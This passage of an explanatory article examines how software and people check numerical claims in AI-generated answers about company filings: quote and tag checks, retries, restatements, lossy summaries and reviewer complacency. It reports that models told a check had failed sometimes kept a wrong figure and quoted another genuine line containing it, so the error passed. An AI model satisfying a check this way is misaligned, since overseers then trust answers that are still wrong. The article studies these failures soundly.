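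A detector's error rates can also change with the model that wrote the answer. Cho and colleagues used two models to write their hallucinations, and the difference in detection was largest for answers that missed the point of the question. GPT-5 caught 82 percent of these when GPT-4o had written them but 41 percent when Gemini 2.5 Flash had. GPT-4o tended to drift off the subject, while Gemini used nearby facts from the same document, which look more relevant. FinGround's detector was steadier, with its F1 falling from 91.4 percent to about 88 percent on answers by Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not written any of its training examples.

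Tests outside finance have produced much larger drops. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested detectors for open models, including some that read a model's internal activity, on how often they ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a faithful one. Guessing would score 0.5. Two detectors reached 0.91 on one test set, but on RAGTruth, a harder set of answers from retrieval systems, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. *PARALLAX* attributes much of the field's apparent progress to how researchers build their tests. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), mostly at Amazon, found that no existing benchmark for detectors had all the properties they considered necessary, and that tests with long retrieved contexts were especially scarce.

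A detector's published score can help a company choose which detectors to try, but the company can't use it to predict how many invented answers will reach its users. To estimate that number, the company needs people to label a random sample of its own system's answers, including refusals and answers that the detector passed.

Guo and colleagues came closer to this by having 24 analysts at a financial firm use FinGround for four weeks. The analysts asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings and reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed. About 15 of these were calculated figures, like Halden's margin, whose inputs the search had not retrieved. The system may have missed more, because the count includes only what the analysts noticed while working. They particularly valued explanations that showed the source's figure beside the one in the answer, and citations of the exact table cell,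 which let them check a figure in seconds.

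## How can software check the numbers in an answer?

The detectors described above are also models, so they can misread a table just as the answering model can. Ordinary software can look up a number, compare it with its source and repeat the calculation, and it gives the same result every time. But the simplest of these checks only show that a number appears in a document, so Halden's 462 million dollars would pass them.

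### The Halden answer, check by check

Suppose Halden's chatbot must give a page number and a quoted line for each figure used to calculate its answer of 11 percent. It quotes one line with 2025 revenue and another with 2024 operating income.

| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The cited pages and the pages the model received | Pass |
| Quote | The quoted lines and the text of those pages | Pass, word for word |
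| Number | The figures used and the quoted lines | Pass, 4,200 and 462 are both there |
| Arithmetic | 462 / 4,200 and the stated answer | Pass, 0.11 |
| Item | The figures' tags and the definition of operating margin | Pass, revenue and operating income |
| Unit and scale | The units and scales in the two tags | Pass, both in millions of dollars |
| Period | The dates in the tags and the year in the question | Fail, 462 belongs to 2024 |

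The first four checks need only the answer and the retrieved pages. The other three depend on what each figure means, which software can read from its inline XBRL tag. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) shows a tag from Apple's annual report for 2021. The printed figure is "880", and the tag identifies it as Apple's proceeds from issuing common stock between September 29, 2019 and September 26, 2020, in US dollars, rounded to the nearest million. A similar tag on Halden's 462 would give dates in 2024.

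Software can also catch this error with a simpler rule that both inputs to a margin must cover the same period. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in a larger set of checks. The rule can't apply to every formula, because a growth rate needs figures from two periods. It would also pass a margin calculated entirely from 2024 figures when the question asks about another year, so the software still has to compare the dates with the question.

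After the period check fails, the software can also use the tags to find the missing figure. It looks up operating income for fiscal 2025, finds 378 million dollars and calculates 9 percent, without searching for passages again.

### Genuine quotes, wrong figures

In *Show Your Work*, Krishna Nandula measured how many wrong answers get past the page, quote and number checks. The benchmark, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 45 large US companies. The companies' own XBRL tags provide the answer key, so a program can grade every answer. Each question comes with three pages, one of which contains the figure for 875 of the questions. The other 125 questions come with no page that contains it, so the correct reply is "not found".

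The test covered ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each model had to return a value, its scale, a page number and a quoted line. A program accepted the answer if it had the right format, cited a page the model had received, quoted that page word for word and gave a value that appeared in the quote. It ignored plus and minus signs because filings show negative numbers in different ways.

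In the plain set-up, models had one attempt and no extended reasoning. The share of answerable questions that a model answered correctly, with evidence that passed checking, ranged from 17.1 percent for OLMo-3-7B to 82.7 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Across all ten models, the share was 79.2 percent for current figures in the main financial statements, but 46.0 percent for figures on business segments and 41.4 percent for numbers in prose.

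On answerable questions, the ten models also gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57 percent had the wrong scale or unit, 30 percent came from another period or column of the right line, and 13 percent were for the wrong item. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line but gave the third of its four figures, −2,874 million dollars, instead of the fourth, 3,145 million. The answer passed because the quote was genuine and contained the number.

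The checks were least useful when the evidence was missing. Each model correctly declined to answer between 77.6 and 100 percent of the 125 questions with missing evidence. Together the models failed to decline 82 times, and 73 of those replies were invented answers that passed every check, so the program stopped at most nine. A model can quote a real line even when its figure is for something else, as Halden's chatbot did.

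Of the 6,310 answers that passed every check, 1,017 (16 percent) were wrong, counting both kinds of error. The share was about 5 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and more than 23 percent for Phi-4. A passing quote is therefore much better evidence that an answer is correct for some models than for others.

These rates may not hold for larger models or for a complete RAG system. The models had only three pages to read, and for answerable questions the right page was always among them. An AI assistant judged 98 of the last 100 questions it sampled to be sound, but Nandula did not independently verify the full sample. Fixed rules sorted the errors into types, without the planned manual review. For 30 answerable questions, the page did not state the unit, but excluding those questions only lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57 to 54 percent.

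Nandula suggests also requiring the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units, and checking that both apply to the chosen figure. Halden's chatbot would then have to quote the "2024" above the 462. But this works only if the retrieved passage includes the heading, and splitting a document often cuts it off.

### Trying again after a failed check

A developer might ask the model to try again whenever an answer fails a check. In a second set-up, Nandula told each model which check had failed, without revealing the correct answer, and allowed one more attempt. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed could not fall, because the program retried only the answers that had failed.

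The number of wrong answers that passed rose by a statistically significant amount for four models. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest increase, from 102 to 124. Across all ten models, retries on answerable questions added 204 correct answers and 79 wrong ones to those that passed. So 28 percent of the newly passed answers were wrong, compared with 15 percent of those that passed on the first attempt.

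Telling a model that its value does not appear in the line it quoted can lead it to keep the value and look for a line that contains it. For example, Halden's chatbot might first give 462 million for 2025 with a misquoted line. On the second attempt, it could exactly copy the 2024 line, which contains 462 million, and the same wrong figure would pass the check.

Reasoning before answering worked better. It reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check for all five models that offer it, and the reduction was statistically significant for four of them. The number fell from 112 to 56 for gpt-oss-20b and from 36 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy rose for four of the models but fell from 82.7 to 74.6 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, mainly because that model reached its length limit on 180 questions and gave no readable answer to 88 of them. On the answerable questions it finished, it scored 85.1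 percent with reasoning and 84.4 percent without. Reasoning also made the models write 8 to 67 times as much text, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

### Repeating the arithmetic

Software can catch a model's arithmetic mistakes by repeating the calculation. Small models often make such mistakes. Rajpurohit and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 100 financial calculations, and it got 29 right. In one case it reported a fall of 9.44 percent as a rise of 6.83 percent. Larger models make far fewer mistakes, and GPT-5 got 49 of 50 calculations right.

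Even a correct calculation may use the wrong inputs. Guan and colleagues examined 190 wrong answers from financial agents. They had a model assign each answer to the earliest cause of its error:

| Cause | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 |
| Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 |
| Figures that are not comparable | 8 |
| Wrong or outdated period | 3 |
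| Arithmetic or sign | 2 |

Repeating the arithmetic would probably catch only a small fraction of the errors, even if many of these labels, which no person checked, are wrong. For example, when asked how significant Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment was, the agent divided the segment's revenue by the whole company's revenue and got 19.1 percent. It should have divided by the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which it had also retrieved, to get the expected answer of 17.5 percent.

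Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested in *FAITH* how well models find and calculate figures when the evidence is present. They took sentences from the annual reports of 453 companies in the S&P 500, hid one figure at a time, and asked models to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. For Halden, a sentence might read "operating margin fell to [blank]", with operating profit and revenue given in a table. The original sentence contains the correct figure, so a bank could build the same kind of test from its private documents.

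A figure was kept only if three models all judged that the context was enough to recover it. In a trial, experts agreed with 276 of 287 such judgments. This filter may remove the hardest cases, where the models disagree. The table gives the percentage of figures that each model restored correctly.

| | All figures | Read from one cell | One item compared across periods or categories | Two different items | Three or more items or steps |
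|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of figures | 2,406 | 1,606 | 635 | 135 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |

(Claude's scores by type imply about 92 percent overall, not 95.6, so at least one number in its row must be wrong.)

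Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the calculation becomes more complex. GPT-4.1's scores fit this pattern, but Gemini and Llama did better on calculations with two items than on reading a single cell. The steepest drop is in the last column, which is based on only ten figures.

Scale errors were common here too. Llama 3.3 70B often gave the right digits at the wrong scale, such as "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting only these errors would raise its accuracy from 37.0 to 57.7 percent.

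One sentence hid the $20.2 million that a fund paid for a 90 percent stake in a venture. The venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, partly with a mortgage. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 took 90 percent of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the mortgage from a table, subtracted it from the price before taking 90 percent, and got the right answer. Software that only recalculated 0.9 × 62.1 would have confirmed the wrong answer of $55.9 million, because the multiplication is correct.

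A checking program also needs a rule for how close two numbers must be to count as a match. *FAITH* rounds both to the precision of the coarser one, so 1,230 million matches 1.23 billion. Under that rule, an answer of 400 million dollars would also match Halden's 378 million. A stricter rule that allowed a difference of only half a million for a figure reported in millions would reject 400 million, but it would also reject a reasonable "about 380 million".

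### Letting code supply the numbers

A system can do the calculations in code, instead of checking the model's, and let the model write only the surrounding text. FinVeriQA, a prototype by Rajpurohit and colleagues, uses this design. It is meant to take numbers from XBRL data and explanations from retrieved passages.

In one system, a small decision model called Laya chooses one of five routes for each question: numbers, the tone of a filing, live share prices, filing text, or a refusal if the user wants investment advice. Laya chose correctly for 51 of 60 test questions, compared with 39 for keyword rules and 31 for Mistral-7B. On the numbers route, a Python program calculates changes in revenue and records them in notes. Mistral-7B then writes the answer from the notes, and another program checks that every cited source exists and that every number in the answer appears in the notes. If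 the answer fails twice, the system discards it and fills in a fixed template from the notes.

Mistral-7B copied all ten share prices correctly when they were in its prompt, but without live prices its answers were wrong by 210 percent on average. For questions about filing text, the search placed a suitable passage in the top five results for 38 of 50 questions.

The researchers had not finished connecting the XBRL data, so their results don't show how well that part works. The sample file that caused the NVIDIA error also led the system to answer a question about the tone of Alphabet's annual report with text about AMD, and that answer passed the final check too.

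In a separate experiment, Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 passages from filings and raised or lowered one figure in each by between 18 and 27 percent. Mistral-7B then answered questions about those figures. A check against the altered passage flagged 35 percent of its answers, all of which were wrong, while a check against the original passage flagged 77 percent. Asking the model each question five times did not expose the problem either, because its answers agreed with each other about as often when the passage was altered as when it was intact.

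The 77 percent is an upper limit because it depends on the checker having a correct copy of the source. Even when the passages were intact, half of the model's answers were wrong, and neither check flagged any of them. Both checks test only whether a figure appears in the text, so they accept a wrong number if it appears elsewhere in the same passage. For the same reason, the 462 million would pass a check against Halden's original annual report.

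### Tying each figure to its tag

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built a checker that looks up what each figure should be. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the evidence, then proposes the items, period, unit and formula needed for an answer.
2. Software finds the tagged figure for each item, with the right period and unit. It uses the filed value, whatever the answer says.
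3. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether mathematical statements can all be true together, compares the result with the answer.

For Halden, with *v* for the chatbot's answer in percent, the solver would test

$$x_1=378,\qquad x_2=4200,\qquad \hat v=100\,\frac{x_1}{x_2}=9,\qquad |\hat v-v|\leq 0.5$$

When *v* is 11, the last condition fails and VeriFin rejects the answer. VeriFin abstains if it can't find a required figure or formula.

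Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. None of the accepted answers whose correctness they could determine was wrong. On their own set of 600 questions, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers from Qwen3-30B and no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

That set suits the method unusually well because each question asks for a subtotal hidden from the page, and the answer key comes from the same XBRL calculation rules that VeriFin can use. On 67 FinanceBench questions, VeriFin accepted 34 of GPT-5.5's answers and abstained on 20. All the accepted answers whose correctness was known were correct.

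VeriFin also rejects some correct answers, including 37 of GPT-5.5's answers to the 600 questions. Some of these errors came from misreading the question or the evidence. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026. The final comparison follows fixed rules, but a language model helps choose what to compare.

Guan and colleagues used the same kind of lookup in FinVerify and added checks of publication dates, comparability and definitions. On the 600 questions, a small Claude model had given 96 wrong numerical answers. FinVerify rejected 94 of them, accepted one and abstained on one. It was much less useful on TAT-QA, a set of questions with only a passage and a table as evidence, and no tags. There, 92.1 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 90.9 percent of all answers.

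On longer answers from financial agents, FinVerify had a different drawback: it did not accept more than half of the correct ones. Of 357 answers, 167 were correct. FinVerify accepted 69 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, while a model judge accepted 155 correct and 120 wrong. The answers FinVerify accepted were therefore more reliable (77 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for the judge). However, the comparison favours FinVerify, because the judge couldn't read the filing tables and the researchers had designed FinVerify's checks around the wrong answers in this set.

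Tags can also make a second attempt more useful. When Hall and colleagues only asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to revise rejected answers, it corrected 23.1 percent of them. When they also told it which filed values and formula conflicted with its answer, it corrected 40.5 percent on the first attempt. The two rates come from different groups of answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The feedback can also give away most of the solution, since a model given both inputs and the formula only has to divide. But the model can't pass by finding another line with the same number, because the second check also uses the filed values.

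Stronger models still need such checks. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about SEC filings. They scored separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right entity, item, period, unit and scope. They call a number that passes only the first test a "right number, wrong account" error. This category includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, so Halden's 11 percent would be one of these errors.

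| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that match their source | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Right number, wrong account: all questions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Financial statements only | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Reports of shareholdings only | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra answered that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of a video game company. One firm in the group held 256, but the group as a whole held 2,854,645. Errors of this kind made up 68 to 82 percent of the claims that failed at least one test, so a program that only checks whether the number appears in the source would miss most of these models' remaining errors.

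The exact rates depend on the scoring program. Fixing faults in it raised the share of Claude's numbers that passed the second test from 70.8 to 93.8 percent, although no answer changed. A financial analyst who later reviewed a sample was slightly stricter than the corrected program. The search also missed some of the evidence, especially for shareholdings, where this caused some of the errors.

### Figures without a reliable tag

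The SEC's tagging rules mainly cover the financial statements, so figures in earnings call transcripts and most earnings press releases have no tags. Measures that a company defines itself, such as Halden's adjusted operating income, usually appear outside the statements. Private companies don't file annual reports with the SEC, so a bank checking a private borrower's accounts may have only a PDF.

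For some untagged documents, researchers can write rules to replace the tags. Zhu and colleagues did this for Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their shareholdings. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars before January 3, 2023, and in dollars from that date, so the software has to check the filing date to interpret a value. The whole benchmark needed 216 rules. For 194 of them, the researchers had to choose between reasonable options that could have given different answers.

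Even tagged figures can be hard to match. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) explains that a company may create its own tag when no standard one fits, which can make companies harder to compare. A company may also rearrange its statements. For 2020, Apple's 2021 report lists $880 million from issuing stock and −$126 million for "other" financing. The next report combines the two into a single $754 million. Martin points out that both reports were correct when Apple filed them. But software that searched the later report's cash flow statement for the $880 million would not find it, and might wrongly flag the figure as invented by a model.

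Tags can also be wrong. A staff reminder reproduced by XBRL US (2025) describes a company whose filing gave the market value of its publicly held shares as $78 million but tagged it as $78. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) reports a similar case, in which a company tagged $800 million as $8 billion. Reminders listed in the SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* (2024) also cover wrong dates, negative values and tags that change from year to year. Martin found that Palantir, a software company, had attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines.

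Software can partly check the tags in a filing by testing whether its totals add up, because companies declare which lines make up each total. Martin checked 104,408 declared totals in the annual reports of 200 companies, and 87.7 percent added up exactly. Most of the others were missing a number for at least one declared part in that period. Among totals with a number for every part, 98.7 percent added up. The SEC's filing system accepts reports even if their totals don't add up.

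Other researchers use such inconsistencies to test models. *FinAuditing* requires models to interpret automatic warnings about errors in tags. *Herculean* (2026) requires them to give both the value a company reported and the value that the rest of its filing implies.

Checking software can also make mistakes. *AUDITFLOW* (2026), a rule-based system for verifying XBRL filings, looks up a figure by its item and period but does not compare units at that step. If a filing gave the same item in two currencies, the lookup could return the wrong figure.

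A mismatch between an answer and a tag therefore doesn't prove the answer is wrong. Software can first compare the tag with the figure printed on the page, and abstain if they disagree. When a figure has no tag, the page, quote, number and arithmetic checks still work. For Halden's adjusted operating income, the software could confirm the quoted line was genuine, but it would have to mark the period and definition as unchecked.

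## What do checks against retrieved text miss, and who catches it?

A figure can come with a genuine quotation, the correct tag and the right period, and still be out of date because a later document replaced it. Suppose Halden's original annual report for 2025 gives operating income of 378 million dollars on revenue of 4,200 million, an operating margin of 9 percent. Months later, the company discovers that it left out 42 million dollars of wheat costs and files an amended report, Form 10-K/A, which lowers operating income to 336 million and the margin to 8 percent. An analyst asks the chatbot for the 2025 margin, the search returns passages from the original report only, and the chatbot answers 9 percent.

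This answer passes all the checks described above. The passages contain both figures for the right year, so the context is sufficient. Every claim has support, the quoted lines are genuine, the tags show the right item, unit and period, and 378 divided by 4,200 is 0.09.

### Why a more accurate checker doesn't help

A check of this kind has two inputs, the answer *A* and the retrieved context *C*, and returns a verdict *V*(*A*, *C*). Imagine one case in which Halden never amended its report, so 9 percent is true, and another in which it did but the search missed the amendment, so 9 percent is false. The chatbot gives the same answer from the same passages in both cases, so

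$$A_1=A_2,\quad C_1=C_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad V(A_1,C_1)=V(A_2,C_2)$$

The check must either accept both the true answer and the false one or reject both. Detectors also make many mistakes, but even a detector that made none would accept the outdated margin.

A language model used as the checker might have information about the amendment from its training, but only if Halden filed the amendment before then. Software that looks up tags in all of Halden's filings is more likely to find the amended value, because it searches more than the retrieved passages. It would find two values for the same item and year and need a rule for choosing between them.

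Missing documents other than amendments can also change an answer. Each row below makes a separate change to the original Halden case.

| What the search missed | Answer from the retrieved passages | What the missing text shows |
|---|---|---|
| An amended annual report | The margin was 9 percent | Operating income was 336 million dollars, so the margin was 8 percent |
| A footnote about a factory sale | The margin was 9 percent | The 378 million includes a one-off gain of 84 million, and the margin without it was 7 percent |
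| A heading that says "adjusted" | Operating income was 420 million dollars | The 420 million leaves out some costs, and the standard figure was 378 million |
| A later report, after each share became two | Earnings were 2.52 dollars per share | Earnings were 1.26 dollars per share on the new share count |

In the footnote case, the 9 percent figure is true but misleading. An analyst who uses it to forecast next year's profit will in effect assume that Halden can sell a factory every year.

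### Several published figures for one question

Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, came across this problem while testing a new design for web search. They gave GPT-5-mini a live web search tool and asked it 50 questions, each about a single fact in a company's financial filings. It scored zero on 38 of them. The researchers found that in these failures the model reliably identified the right company but gave the wrong figure.

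They describe three causes, without counting how often each occurred:

- Sources conflicted. An original annual report, a later amendment, an adjusted figure and a financial data website could each give a different value for the same item.
- The number of shares changed. For AIM ImmunoTech, a drug company, the expected answer was a loss of 0.12 dollars per share, but the web gave a loss of 30.92 dollars.
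- Definitions differed. One company's administrative expenses were 10.1 million dollars in the filing and 76.3 million on the web, where the total also included operations that the company had discontinued.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between AIM ImmunoTech's two loss-per-share figures to changes in the share count, such as a reverse split. A reverse split merges several old shares into one, which raises the loss per share in proportion. But 30.92 is about 258 times 0.12, an unusually large ratio for a reverse split, so the two figures may also cover different periods.

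Chen and colleagues accept that many of the model's figures were defensible. The answer key took each figure from a single filing, so a model that found a later, corrected figure would have scored zero, and the 38 failures can't all be counted as false answers.

The same model averaged 0.79 out of 1 on these questions when it received passages from the filings, but less than 0.2 when it searched the web. Chen and colleagues conclude that only a search of the authoritative filing resolves the conflict. That is right if the user wants to know what a certain filing contains. In the Halden case, though, the original filing has the outdated figure. A closed collection raises the score by excluding conflicting sources, but it can also exclude the source that contains the correction.

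Errors mattered less on questions that compare several companies, because a wrong figure for one company often leaves the ranking unchanged. With web search, the model averaged 0.54 on these questions. In 17 of 50 comparisons using passages from the filings, the model gave the right answer although the search had missed some of the necessary passages. In 5 of those 17, the retrieved text didn't mention the winning company.

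A careful checker could catch those five by looking for each company listed in the question. But Chen and colleagues had added most of these lists, because the original questions only referred to "the documents above". If an analyst asks which large food company has the highest margin, and the search finds four of the five, nothing in the retrieved passages shows that a fifth exists.

When two published figures conflict, a system can give both: "Halden's original 2025 annual report implies an operating margin of 9 percent. Its amended report lowers this to 8 percent." Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone valuing the company today needs the amended figure, while someone studying why the share price moved when Halden first published its results needs the original.

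### Summaries that leave out the qualification

Claim checks start from the answer and look for support in the source. They don't normally start from the source and look for important facts missing from the answer. The two directions give different measures:

$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{supported claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{important source facts in the answer}}{\text{all important source facts}}$$

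A one-sentence summary that gives Halden's margin as 9 percent can have perfect support but very low coverage. Coverage is also harder to measure, because someone has to decide which facts are important.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested whether summaries change the judgement a reader draws from a document. They collected 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from the large US companies in the S&P 100 index. GPT-5.4-mini condensed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4 to 5 percent of its length.

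A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then read either the full text or the summary. It estimated the probability that the document pointed to a fall of more than 5 percent in the company's shares over the next quarter ("bear"), a rise of more than 5 percent ("bull"), or something in between ("neutral"). These labels resemble sell, buy and hold, but the instructions were to assess the effect of this one document rather than make a full investment recommendation. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and took the most likely label.

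The model also judged the full text a second time, because its judgement varies a little each time. The table shows the total cost of producing the summaries and how often the label differed from the first judgement of the full text.

| What the second model read | Label changed, quarterly reports | Label changed, earnings calls | Cost, reports | Cost, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 11.0% | 8.8% | – | – |
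| A plain summary | 33.0% | 23.9% | $6.69 | $3.83 |
| A summary written to keep qualifications | 21.3% | 22.2% | $8.06 | $3.82 |
| Two models' summaries, merged | 24.7% | 22.9% | $9.76 | $6.52 |
| The better of two summaries, chosen by checking the source | 20.3% | 18.5% | $9.07 | $7.52 |

Plain summaries changed the label about three times as often as a second reading of the full text. Many judgements also moved without changing the label. For each document, the researchers calculated

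$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|p_{\text{summary}}(v)-p_{\text{full}}(v)\right|$$

where *v* runs over the three labels and *p* is the probability of each. For quarterly reports, *d* averaged 0.172 with a plain summary and 0.078 on a second reading. In other words, the summary moved about 17 percentage points of probability from one label to another, compared with 8 for rereading.

The result held when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the reader. Plain summaries changed the label for 29.9 percent of reports and 25.9 percent of calls. In a smaller test of longer summaries, label changes stayed well above the rereading rate even with 40 bullet points.

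A changed label isn't necessarily wrong, because Lee and colleagues compared each summary with a model's judgement of the full text, not with human analysts' decisions. That judgement was also inconsistent, as two single readings of the same full report disagreed 16.3 percent of the time.

To find out what the summaries had lost, the researchers split each report into facts and had a model sort them. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Qualifying facts change how a reader should interpret a headline fact, such as by showing that a gain was temporary. Qualifying facts made up 25 percent of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9 percent in the plain summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the qualifying facts.

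The researchers then put the missing qualifying facts back into the summaries that had changed the label. This brought back the original label in 37 percent of these reports. Adding boilerplate or randomly chosen facts instead did so in 16 to 19 percent, so some of the recovery came from chance or extra text. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, at 33 percent against 19 to 27 percent.

This is fairly good evidence that omission alone can change a judgement. The study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from omission, because the researchers didn't sort the changed labels by whether the summary also contained a false statement. Most of the labels didn't change back when the qualifications were restored. Still, a check that looks only for invented claims would pass a summary that omitted every qualification, as long as the remaining facts were accurate.

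### Searching for evidence against the answer

To address these gaps, a system could run a second search for evidence against its draft answer. For Halden's 9 percent, it might search for "10-K/A", "restated", "one-off gain" and "adjusted operating income". The closest test of this idea is in the last row of the table above, though that test is limited to contrary evidence within a document the system already has.

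In that method, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each write a summary. An agent finds where the summaries disagree, searches the original document for the relevant terms, and reads short extracts. It must make at least four such checks. It then chooses the summary that exaggerates less or, if both exaggerate to a similar degree, the one that covers more of the important material.

Lee and colleagues give an example from an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, a defence company. Managers said that they could not yet put a value on Golden Dome, a US missile defence project, and that older programmes might still cause losses. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The other kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it. The second model labelled the full transcript and the chosen summary "neutral", but labelled the rejected summary "bull".

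Across all the documents, this method cut label changes from 33.0 to 20.3 percent for quarterly reports and from 23.9 to 18.5 percent for calls. It cost 36 percent more than a plain summary for reports and almost twice as much for calls, though still only about three cents per document. A simpler fix, telling one model to keep the qualifications, lowered the rate for reports to 21.3 percent. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for either kind of document.

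Checking the source made some difference on earnings calls, where the agent's choices changed 18.5 percent of labels, compared with 22.2 percent for a random choice between the same two summaries. But the method depends on the summaries disagreeing, so if both omit the footnote about Halden's factory, nothing prompts the agent to look for it.

For a search across many documents, success depends on several steps. Suppose that there is a 90 percent chance that Halden's amendment is in the collection, an 80 percent chance that the second search finds it if it is there, and a 90 percent chance that the model then recognises the conflict. The chance of catching the outdated margin is

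$$0.9\times0.8\times0.9\approx0.65$$

or 65 percent. A second search with the same index and similar wording could do much worse, because whatever hid the amendment from the first search may hide it again. The search also needs to run on every answer, since the system doesn't know in advance which ones are out of date. If 20 of 1,000 answers rely on replaced figures, the search would catch about 13. If it also raised a false alarm on 5 percent of the others, people would have 49 good answers to recheck.

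More searching can also make an answer worse by bringing in figures based on different definitions or share counts, as GPT-5-mini's web searches did. If the system doesn't have each figure's source and filing date, it may replace a good figure with a bad one.

Ordinary software can check for amendments more cheaply, without a language model, by searching the list of a company's filings and flagging any answer whose source has a later amendment for the same period. This would catch the Halden restatement as soon as the amended report appeared on the list, but it would not catch the footnote, which was already in the original report.

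### What a reviewer needs to see

Many firms rely on a person to catch what the software misses. But if the chatbot cites only the page with the 378 million figure, a reviewer who follows that citation will repeat the software's check, find the same number, and approve the answer without catching what the software missed.

A more useful display would show where the system searched as well as what it found. The layout below is based on the failures described above, not on a trial of the design.

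| What the screen shows | For Halden's 9 percent | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each figure beside its source cell | 378 million and 4,200 million dollars | A misread or invented figure |
| Form and filing date | Original 10-K, with its date | An old source |
| Later filings for the same period | One 10-K/A, not read | A restatement |
| Notes attached to the line | Gain on the sale of a factory | A misleading figure |
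| Definition of the measure | Standard or adjusted operating income | A different measure with a similar name |

The first row matches what analysts valued in the FinGround trial. The third row matters most for the restated margin because it points the reviewer to a document the chatbot never received.

### When errors are too rare to notice

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have started to worry about automation complacency, in which workers overlook a model's mistakes because it is usually right. The worry is plausible, and better models could make the complacency worse. Analysts in the FinGround trial reported one missed hallucination for every 68 questions. At that rate, a reviewer would approve dozens of good answers between errors and could easily stop checking them against the filings.

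A count of reported errors can't show how many the reviewers missed. A firm could estimate this by secretly planting wrong answers among the real ones. Suppose that it plants 50 and the reviewers find 35, or 70 percent. If they also find 14 real errors in the same period, the estimated total is

$$\frac{14}{35/50}=20$$

so about 6 real errors got through. With only 50 planted answers, the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 percent, which puts the total between about 17 and 25. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers might catch every planted 90 percent margin and still approve the outdated 9 percent, so the firm should plant restated and misleading figures as well as obvious inventions. It would also have to remove the planted answers before they reached a customer.

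### The KPMG report

A professional firm's name on a document doesn't guarantee that someone checked its claims. In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, which included examples of how large organisations used AI. It had withdrawn the report by June 13, 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed how they use AI. KPMG was investigating.

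GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found the errors and attributed them to AI hallucinations. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but the Financial Times also confirmed that the claims were false, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and every organisation named disputed what KPMG had written about it.

The cause of the errors is less certain. The Decoder suggests that careless use of AI search may be to blame, based on the report's poor citations. If so, the system may have found the wrong pages or misread the right ones, or the writers may have added claims afterwards. The failure of review is clearer. KPMG could have checked each claim before publication by asking the organisation concerned, but the false claims stayed public for about eight months.

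Published errors can also become evidence for new answers. International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* quotes Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, who says such reports "poison the well of information" and calls the resulting errors "secondary hallucinations". Before KPMG withdrew the report, a RAG system answering a question about how UBS used AI could have retrieved it, quoted it accurately and passed every check against the retrieved text. A system with a copy saved in a private collection could still give the same answer.

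### What FINRA asks of brokerage firms

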